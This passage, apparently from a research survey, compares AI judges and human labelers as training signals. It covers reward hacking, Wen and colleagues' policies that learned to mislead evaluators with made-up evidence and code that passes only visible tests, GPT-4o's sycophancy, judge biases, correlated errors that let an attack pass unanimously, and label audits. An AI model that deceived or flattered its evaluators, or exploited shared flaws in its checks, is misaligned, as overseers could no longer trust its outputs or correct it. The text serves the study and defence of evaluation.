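Surprisingly, gpt-oss-120b did well here despite failing badly as Liu and colleagues' reference judge. It may be harder to fool when it checks specific criteria one at a time than when it gives an overall score, though the prompts and training also differed. The rubrics also had gaps. Strong judges preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model when they used a rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness.

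### People who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment with human evaluators. Its models have 7 billion parameters and are several generations old, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because people evaluated a model's answers both before and after training.

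In one task, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, who had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators could consult the story or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

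The policies never trained on these people's verdicts. On the story questions, they trained against either a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, or a specialized one trained on human judgments of similar arguments. On the programming tasks, the policies were rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks human evaluators tended to run.

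| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers after its training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. With the specialized reward model, evaluators did worse than chance at judging them. Reduced effort doesn't explain the change, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540). The change was also widespread, with between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators making more mistakes, depending on the task and reward.

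The trained policies made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, a trained policy's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem was easier to read and passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but it often failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who checks a few answers by hand could be fooled in the same way.

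However, the experiment has serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the policy received only the beginning of each story during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it. Since the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and earned nothing extra for it, it had little to learn except persuasion.

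Chandna and colleagues used a newer model, gave both the policy and the general reward model the full story, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two parts of the experiment. The same problem was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the task descriptions were cut short. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model's limited information was deliberate and followed earlier work.

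The 2024 experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces a model that misleads people. It is still good evidence that a policy trained against a badly informed substitute for people can learn to fool the people themselves, because the evaluators had access to the whole story and yet approved far more wrong answers after training.

### Users' reactions as a reward

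The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' votes, is the clearest public case of something similar in a widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the votes probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

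Before release, the update's scores on OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial measured approval, which was also part of the reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval.

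OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since said that problems with a model's behavior can block a release even when user trials look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change its training methods.

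In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers added this reward to the usual ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts more weight received 28 percent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much weight on hearts also taught the model to add affectionate goodbyes, because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation.

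A year later, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They had developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they found several biases in users' reactions:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favors long answers over questions.
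- They tend to approve of messages at the end of a conversation, which rewards flattery and goodbyes.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the reward model can score the topic and ignore the quality.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

Paid labelers' preferences, the main reward for these models, also caused problems. A reward model trained on labeled conversations from real users rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. But a reward model for conversations from internal testing rated version 12 higher only 43.7 percent of the time, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The model had also started using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues decided to keep future versions'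 win rate on the first reward model below 65 percent, and the next three versions did better with users. The team now uses predicted user reactions only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

These cases show that a signal can be accurate before a model trains on it and still be a poor training target. In Han and colleagues' tests, the predicted number of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real number for ten earlier models that hadn't trained on hearts. A developer might be tempted to take such a result as evidence that the reward model is safe to optimize.

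### Speed, visibility and correction

A policy can learn to exploit an AI judge quickly because the judge can score as many answers as the policy writes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the sharp rise came after at least 700 steps of at least 1,024 answers each, so the policy had received more than 700,000 verdicts. People would need over 35,000 hours to give that many at three minutes each. But policies rarely train on people's verdicts directly. A reward model trained on those verdicts can score answers about as fast as an AI judge, so the policy can find its weaknesses about as quickly. Exploiting people therefore takes longer only to the extent that their weaknesses differ from the reward model's.

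The exploits that fooled AI judges were much easier for a person to notice. Anyone who asked for an essay and received a refusal would know that the policy had failed, even though a leading benchmark ranked it near the top in creative writing. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, however, couldn't see what was wrong with many of the answers they were assigned to check. Sycophancy is somewhere in between, because a single flattering reply may just seem friendly, but the pattern became obvious once millions of people were using the model.

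A developer can change an AI judge's instructions in minutes, while retraining thousands of labelers takes much longer and may not help them spot subtle errors. But changing the instructions may not work either. Liu and colleagues' new instructions failed, and when Lyu and colleagues blocked one worthless kind of answer in four runs, the policy found another weakness each time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly omitting some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the policy can't rely on one template that satisfies them all.

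Another option is to stop training before the damage occurs. Mahmoud and colleagues took the answers a policy would write when shown the rubric and measured how likely it was to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. The measure needs no second judge, but it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric itself.

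With human feedback, the fixes that worked changed parts of the process other than the human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues gave the reward model the missing story, OpenAI restored an older model, and Meta limited how far it would pursue a high score. Wen and colleagues suggest giving evaluators better tools, but they didn't test whether better tools or more time would have helped their own evaluators.

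These comparisons all combine experiments that used different models, tasks and amounts of training. No study has trained copies of one policy against human labels and against a current AI judge for the same number of steps, then measured how often each copy fooled people and AI judges. The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues came closest because it used the same pairs of answers for both kinds of label, but it measured the policies' quality, not whether they had learned to deceive.

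No one has measured how working labelers would score the deceptive answers from Liu and colleagues' policies, or how current AI judges would do on the answers that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators. An especially useful experiment would let a policy exploit each kind of evaluator, correct the evaluator, and then continue training to see how long the correction lasts. The only such evidence for AI judges comes from a few failed prompts and four runs with one weakness blocked, and there is none for human labelers.

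## Measurements of bias and shared error

A policy or an attacker can exploit an AI judge more easily when the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Researchers have measured several patterns, including judges' preferences for answers in a certain position, longer answers and their own answers. They have also measured how often different judges make the same mistake, which matters to developers who hope several judges will be safer than one.

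### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, researchers give the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, its two verdicts contradict each other, so researchers can tell that one is wrong without a human label.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons. They measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50 percent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when tested again, so a judge can be very consistent and still biased.

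The same judge can behave differently on another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary was shown second both times for 794 pairs, and whichever was shown first both times for one pair.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner between summaries of about equal length, they contradicted themselves on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favored the summary next to the article, which was the first if the article came first and the second if it came last. The summaries were very similar, and the researchers suggest that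 judges choose by position when they see little difference in quality. Contradictions fell by 44 to 65 percent when the judges were allowed to answer "equal" and had to consider each criterion before choosing.

If the developer randomizes the order of the answers, position bias mostly adds noise to the labels. It does more damage if a program always puts one model's answers first, because the errors all favor that model or all count against it.

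Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. Before Zarei and colleagues roughly equalized the summaries' lengths, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners averaged only 13 or 14 words more than losers. Afterward, the slightly longer summary won 57 percent. Some of the original advantage may have been deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

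*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by testing judges on answers made longer but no better. Three judges tended to prefer the padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All the judges could still recognize when a longer answer was more complete.

Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges they tested, with correlations below 0.011. Their study and the one on Guardian summaries both tested GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, so improvements in newer models can't fully explain the difference in results. The task and the prompt probably matter too, and a developer can't assume that a bias measured on one kind of answer will be the same on another.

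### A judge's preference for its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher ratings.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested AI judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They looked only at requirements that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge said it had passed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

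On coding problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-5's high ratio is less alarming because 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio describes rare mistakes. The cause may also be something other than favoritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when judging that program. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were slightly above 1.

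Hiding the models' names does very little to reduce AI judges' bias toward their own answers. In a medical test described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers higher than other judges ranked them, even when the names were hidden. Showing the names made this bias about 8 percent smaller.

A judge can also favor answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had large models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from smaller models in the same families. Each judge supported its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other three judges did.

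The researchers show that a simpler measurement would have been misleading. Comparing how each judge treats its own family with how it treats the others made Qwen look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi look unbiased. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so this comparison mixed bias with quality. When the researchers kept the answering family fixed and compared the judges, the gap was 7.6 points for both.

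Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Each token of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge as text from other families, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61 percent.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the measured self-preference is real favoritism. A judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answers with how often it favors wrong answers from an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that judges' uncertainty accounts for about 90 percent of measured self-preference. The cause matters for deciding how to fix a judge, but a wrong label does the same harm in training whether it came from favoritism or uncertainty.

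### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor a model trained on answers from that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and tested this problem in *Preference Leakage*, using three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the students against one another.

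For judges *A* and *B* with students *a* and *b*, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_A(a)-\overline{W}(a)}{\overline{W}(a)}+\frac{W_B(b)-\overline{W}(b)}{\overline{W}(b)}\right)$$

where *W*ₐ with judge *A* as its subscript is the win rate that *A* gives a student, and the bar marks the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student 60 percent and the other judge gives that student 40 percent, the average is 50 and the score is 20 percent.

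With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A second, larger student showed the same pattern. Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how the judges were connected to the training data, using GPT-4o and Gemini models and Mistral students.

| How the judge influenced the student | Leakage score |
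|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between two answers, and the student trained with DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to RLAIF, and its score is much lower than the score when the student copies whole answers. But many developers both use RLAIF and train the student on whole answers. The score also rose steadily as a larger share of the training data came from the judge, and there was no safe threshold.

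The judges did no better than guessing when asked to identify their own students' answers. A small trained classifier correctly identified which student had written an answer 82 percent of the time, so the answers did differ in recognizable ways. Rewriting the answers to remove differences in style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to a familiar style.

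A developer who uses the same model to produce training data and to evaluate the result may therefore overestimate how much the policy has improved.

Shared mistakes are another reason to distrust a related judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a four-option multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, less accurate models looked better than they were, especially those from the same company as that model.

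Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, missing all 20 that the judge misses and 20 more. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 they both miss, the judge marks those 12 correct and the weaker model scores 72 percent instead of 60. A closely related model that misses the same questions but shares 18 of the judge's wrong answers scores 78 percent. In training, such a judge would reinforce the mistakes it shares with the policy.

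### How many independent judges a panel is worth

A developer may ask several judges for a verdict in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. This works less well the more often the judges are wrong about the same comparisons.

Suppose each of *k* judges is wrong with probability *p*. Count an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, so each judge's result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail together. The variance of the panel's average error includes *k* individual variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

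$$\frac{k\,p(1-p)+k(k-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{k^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\left[1+(k-1)r\right]$$

The average error of *n* fully independent judges would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

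*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied the formula to nine judges from seven model families. The judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges.

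Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied preference labels in September 2026. They used five small open models with two prompts each, for a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, which makes the panel equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. They also tested much stronger judges.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit with more such judges |
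|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.391 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, preference labels | 9 | 0.440 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.206 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six strong and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

The effective number measures how much independent evidence the verdicts contain, not how accurate a panel is, so a developer shouldn't choose judges by this number alone. The three strong models in the table were right about 92 percent of the time individually and 93 percent as a panel. The mixed panel had a much higher effective number but was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a second, harder set of comparisons about safety, the mixed panel was slightly more accurate.

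### Different developers, same mistakes

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Each judge was wrong between 28 and 36 percent of the time, so if their errors were independent, all nine would have been wrong on only about one pair in 25,000. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94 percent.

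Some of the items were probably ambiguous, so a judge that disagreed with most people wasn't necessarily wrong. But the correlation was even higher on preference comparisons, which had clearer answers.

Mixing model families did little to reduce the correlation between judges' errors. The correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and averaged 0.39 for judges from different families. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Having the judges reason before answering also made their errors more alike.

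Strong models may be especially prone to making the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies correlated with one another about as much as three Gemini models did. The correlation between a strong judge and a small open one was only 0.07. Kim and colleagues had already found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

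Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without written reasoning. Each judge received the same 5,003 items, each pairing a text, such as an essay or a chatbot reply, with one criterion. The verdicts of three language models repeated 96.0 percent of Jev's most confident errors and 86.5 percent of the Decider's. If the errors had been independent, only about half would have matched.

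On the criteria with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the people who supplied the correct scores. Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the people did on six of seven such tests. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the human raters may have followed unwritten habits, in which case some of these shared "errors" were reasonable readings of the written criteria. Even so, a decision model would rarely have given a developer an independent check. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

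### Agreement and shared errors among people

Human labelers disagree with one another often. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6 percent of the time. Two researchers who labeled 400 comparisons for Awuni and colleagues agreed on 66.5 percent, but they could also call a tie, which makes agreement by chance less likely. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

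A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for the two researchers and would be about 0.45 for InstructGPT's labelers if they had two equally popular options. On six of the rating tasks that Rao and Callison-Burch used, an individual rater matched the rounded average of the other raters' scores between 51 and 73 percent of the time.

Disagreement between people can help, because mistakes that differ from person to person partly cancel out. Kohli applied the effective-number formula to people by drawing ten human labels for each item. The ten labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while the nine AI judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5. The human figures imply an average correlation between people's errors of 0.08 to 0.17.

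This comparison favors people, because the correct answer was the human majority's own choice. If 90 of 100 people made the same mistake, the test would count them as right and the other ten as wrong. The test can therefore measure how much individuals differ from the majority, but not whether the majority is biased. The 100 people also weren't following one company's labeling manual.

People share biases. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated longer summaries as better. In experiments, dense answers and well-argued but wrong ones also misled human evaluators. A confident style could sway evaluators in the same way, but these experiments didn't test confidence separately from length, density or argument.

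Common instructions can create a shared error even among careful people. Suppose a manual leads every labeler to choose the wrong answer on 10 percent of comparisons, and on the rest each person errs independently 20 percent of the time. Each labeler is then wrong on 28 percent of comparisons, and two labelers are both wrong on 13.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.29. By the formula, any number of such labelers is equivalent to at most 3.5 independent ones, and adding more cannot correct the errors caused by the manual.

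A shared pool of labelers could have a similar effect if the labelers have the same training or background, or if many of them secretly use the same chatbot. Hiring another thousand people under the same instructions would add little. The main advantage of people may be that a developer can recruit them from different places and give each group different instructions.

### Why agreement can hide an attack

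Suppose an attacker has a set of texts, each of which fools a given judge 30 percent of the time. If nine judges failed independently, a majority would accept the attacker's answer only about 10 percent of the time. If the same texts fool all nine, the attack succeeds 30 percent of the time, and every success is unanimous. A developer who sends human reviewers only the cases where judges disagree would miss all of these successes.

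Keeping only unanimous labels could make the problem worse. Kohli's judges were unanimous on about 32 percent of items. If 1 percent of the comparisons in a dataset contained a successful attack on a flaw that all the judges share, a filter that kept all of those comparisons and 32 percent of the others would raise the attack's share to 3.1 percent. A harmful edit to a rubric that all the judges use can have the same effect.

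A low average correlation between judges does not guarantee that the panel is reliable. Hossain and colleagues planted false labels on comparisons where judges with a strong position bias already supported the wrong answer. As the share of false labels rose to 20 percent, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel's apparent effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent, but its majority decisions had become less reliable.

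Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for ways to find shared errors without knowing the correct answers. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, they both accept a false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two judges that each err 20 percent of the time will both be wrong in 4 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 10.4 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The joint error rate also depends on how accurate each judge is. When a simple classifier was applied to the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent.

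Their test asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. On three of the datasets, between 8 and 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. Without labels, the test could prove only 2 to 11 percent of the claims that both accepted to be false.

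The test can't detect when two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Similarly, swapping the order of two answers when collecting preference labels exposes a judge that chooses by position, but not a panel that prefers the same bad answer in either order.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out shared errors from the models' internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. An attacker's texts would probably be more like the new datasets.

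### Whether developers can correct a bias

A defender of AI judges could reply that a consistent bias is easier to fix than an inconsistent one. If a judge always gives the first answer the same advantage, the developer can average its scores across both orders. If it favors long answers, the developer can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a correction of this kind that brought AI judges' rankings of chatbots closer to rankings based on human votes. Developers can also test the same AI judge on thousands of cases, which would be slow and expensive with people.

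Several corrections have reduced judges' bias. Li, Sun and colleagues tested five remedies for preference leakage, in which a judge favors models related to it. Using human labels as the standard, they measured how much more often the judge wrongly favored a related model than an unrelated one. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut this gap from 17.8 to 7.3 points. With a prompt written to counter the bias, the gap was 18.3 points.

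Corrections can also reveal that a judge was worse than it seemed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the effect of length from five reward models that chose between correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. Before the correction, DeBERTa chose the correct solution 84 percent of the time when it was the long one and 50 percent when it was the short one. Afterward, both figures were about 46 percent, so the model had been relying on length and could not recognize a correct solution. A Llama-based model had the opposite bias, against long solutions. The correction raised its accuracy on long correct solutions from 56 to 76 percent and barely changed its accuracy on short ones.

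The direction of a bias can differ between models, so a correction designed for one could worsen the bias in another. A developer also has to know which features to measure. Length and position are obvious candidates, but an attacker would look for a weakness that nobody has corrected, and a policy may start exploiting a new one during training.

Trusted labels from outside the panel can reveal errors that all the judges share. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 of them to choose the best way to combine the judges' votes, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A sample of that size can measure a common bias, but it could easily miss a narrow flaw. If a flaw affects 1 percent of comparisons, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them, and one or two examples would look like ordinary mistakes.

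## What an auditor can check in each kind of label

A random sample of trusted labels can miss a narrow flaw, so a developer that suspects tampering has to investigate how particular labels were produced. An auditor can ask four questions about a label: who or what gave it, which instructions applied, whether the same conditions would produce it again, and why the labeler or judge made that choice. Answering one often leaves the others open. For example, the auditor may know which account chose answer A without knowing whether its user took a bribe or misread the manual.

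An auditor can usually rerun an AI judge under nearly the same conditions to check its verdict, while a human labeler asked to judge again remembers the first attempt and may change their mind. However, a human labeler can tell the auditor about a strange instruction or an offer of money, whereas an AI judge has no information about anything outside its prompt and training.

### Checks on people

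A file of human labels should record which account submitted each label, but people sell and rent accounts, so this doesn't prove who did the work. The auditor also needs the labeling manual in force on the day of each label and any messages from supervisors, because a labeling company can change the instructions as it passes them on.

The usual checks on labelers' choices work well against careless labelers but badly against someone who lies only on rare prompts. Suppose a labeler makes 5,000 comparisons, about the average for an InstructGPT contractor, and picks the worse answer only when the prompt is about a certain drug. If 0.5 percent of the prompts are about that drug, 25 of the labels are false.

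Hidden test items are comparisons with known answers that the auditor mixes into the ordinary work. Someone who clicks at random will get about half of them wrong. But there is a 61 percent chance that 100 items drawn at random will include none about the drug.

Repeated labeling means giving the same comparison to a second person. If a colleague repeats 500 of the labeler's comparisons, only two or three will be about the drug, and honest colleagues disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons anyway, so a disagreement on those few reveals little. Giving the labeler the same comparison twice doesn't help either, since someone who lies according to a simple rule will give the same answer both times.

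Auditors can also keep statistics on each worker, such as speed, agreement with colleagues and how often they choose the first answer. In this case, the expected agreement rate falls from 72.6 to 72.4 percent, but chance alone typically moves a rate based on 500 comparisons by about two points.

An auditor who already suspects the drug can detect the manipulation much more easily. If colleagues repeated all 25 of those comparisons, they would agree with an honest labeler on about 18 and with this labeler on about 7. Without a suspect topic, the auditor would have to repeat nearly every comparison, which would double the cost of labeling.

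By interviewing labelers, an auditor can learn things that no statistic shows, such as that a rule was confusing or that a manager told people to favor short answers. But a hesitant explanation is poor evidence of dishonesty, because an honest labeler who formed an opinion on the spot may struggle to explain it, while a liar can give a plausible reason for any one choice.

### Legal limits on monitoring

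Labeling companies also watch workers to try to establish who did the work. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, drew on more than 35 expert interviews for a report on software that measures and manages data workers. The report warns of intrusive monitoring and harsh discipline.

Such monitoring now faces a legal challenge in Europe, where the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform on October 27, 2026, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb says that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers and that its surveillance violates their right to data protection. According to Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026), the complaints concern advertising and analytics trackers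 on workers' devices, repeated face scans by the verification company Persona, and unanswered requests from workers for their own data.

The French complaint alleges that one tracker recorded cursor movements and typing, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate." It said that it discloses its practices and requires consent for them, and that it uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

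The face scans matter most to an auditor, because they make it harder to rent out an account. It is less clear how trackers that send details of a worker's activity to TikTok, LinkedIn or Facebook would help catch fraud, so a regulator could object to the trackers and still allow the scans. Scale AI has no main office in the European Union, so no single regulator will lead the cases, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

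A separate Scale AI tool records workers' screens on some projects. It captures an image about once a minute, according to the company's notice of August 19, 2026, as described in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Workers can refuse, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. In the notice, Scale AI cites "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for the recording. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against the workers' rights.

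The complaints show that monitoring workers can bring legal trouble, but it isn't yet clear how much monitoring the law allows. Even lawful monitoring may be of little use for checking old labels, because Scale AI normally deletes the screen images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and a developer may not notice a bias in its model for months. An image could show a labeler pasting answers into a chatbot, but it probably wouldn't show that the labeler had taken a bribe.

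### Replaying a judge's verdict

To replay an AI judge's verdict, an auditor needs a record of everything that could have affected it.

| What to store | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The supplier may have put a different model behind the same name |
| Full prompt | The wording around the rubric can change the verdict |
| Rubric or principle | Different labels may use different rules, as with the 16 principles that Anthropic drew from at random in 2022 |
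| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters the verdict |
| Input | The judge may choose differently if the question, the answers or their order changes |

The main sampling setting is temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, and higher values make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, and a seed fixes the random draws. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) fixed all three to make the verdicts reproducible.

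A rented judge may still not repeat a verdict exactly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The supplier processes requests from many customers together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the model's additions. These tiny differences can change the verdict when the judge rates both answers almost equally. If the judge reasons in writing first, one changed word can lead to a different argument.

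The supplier may also change its hardware or software, or withdraw the model, as happened during Sunkavalli's study of essay grading. A developer that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid most of these problems by keeping the same software and batch size.

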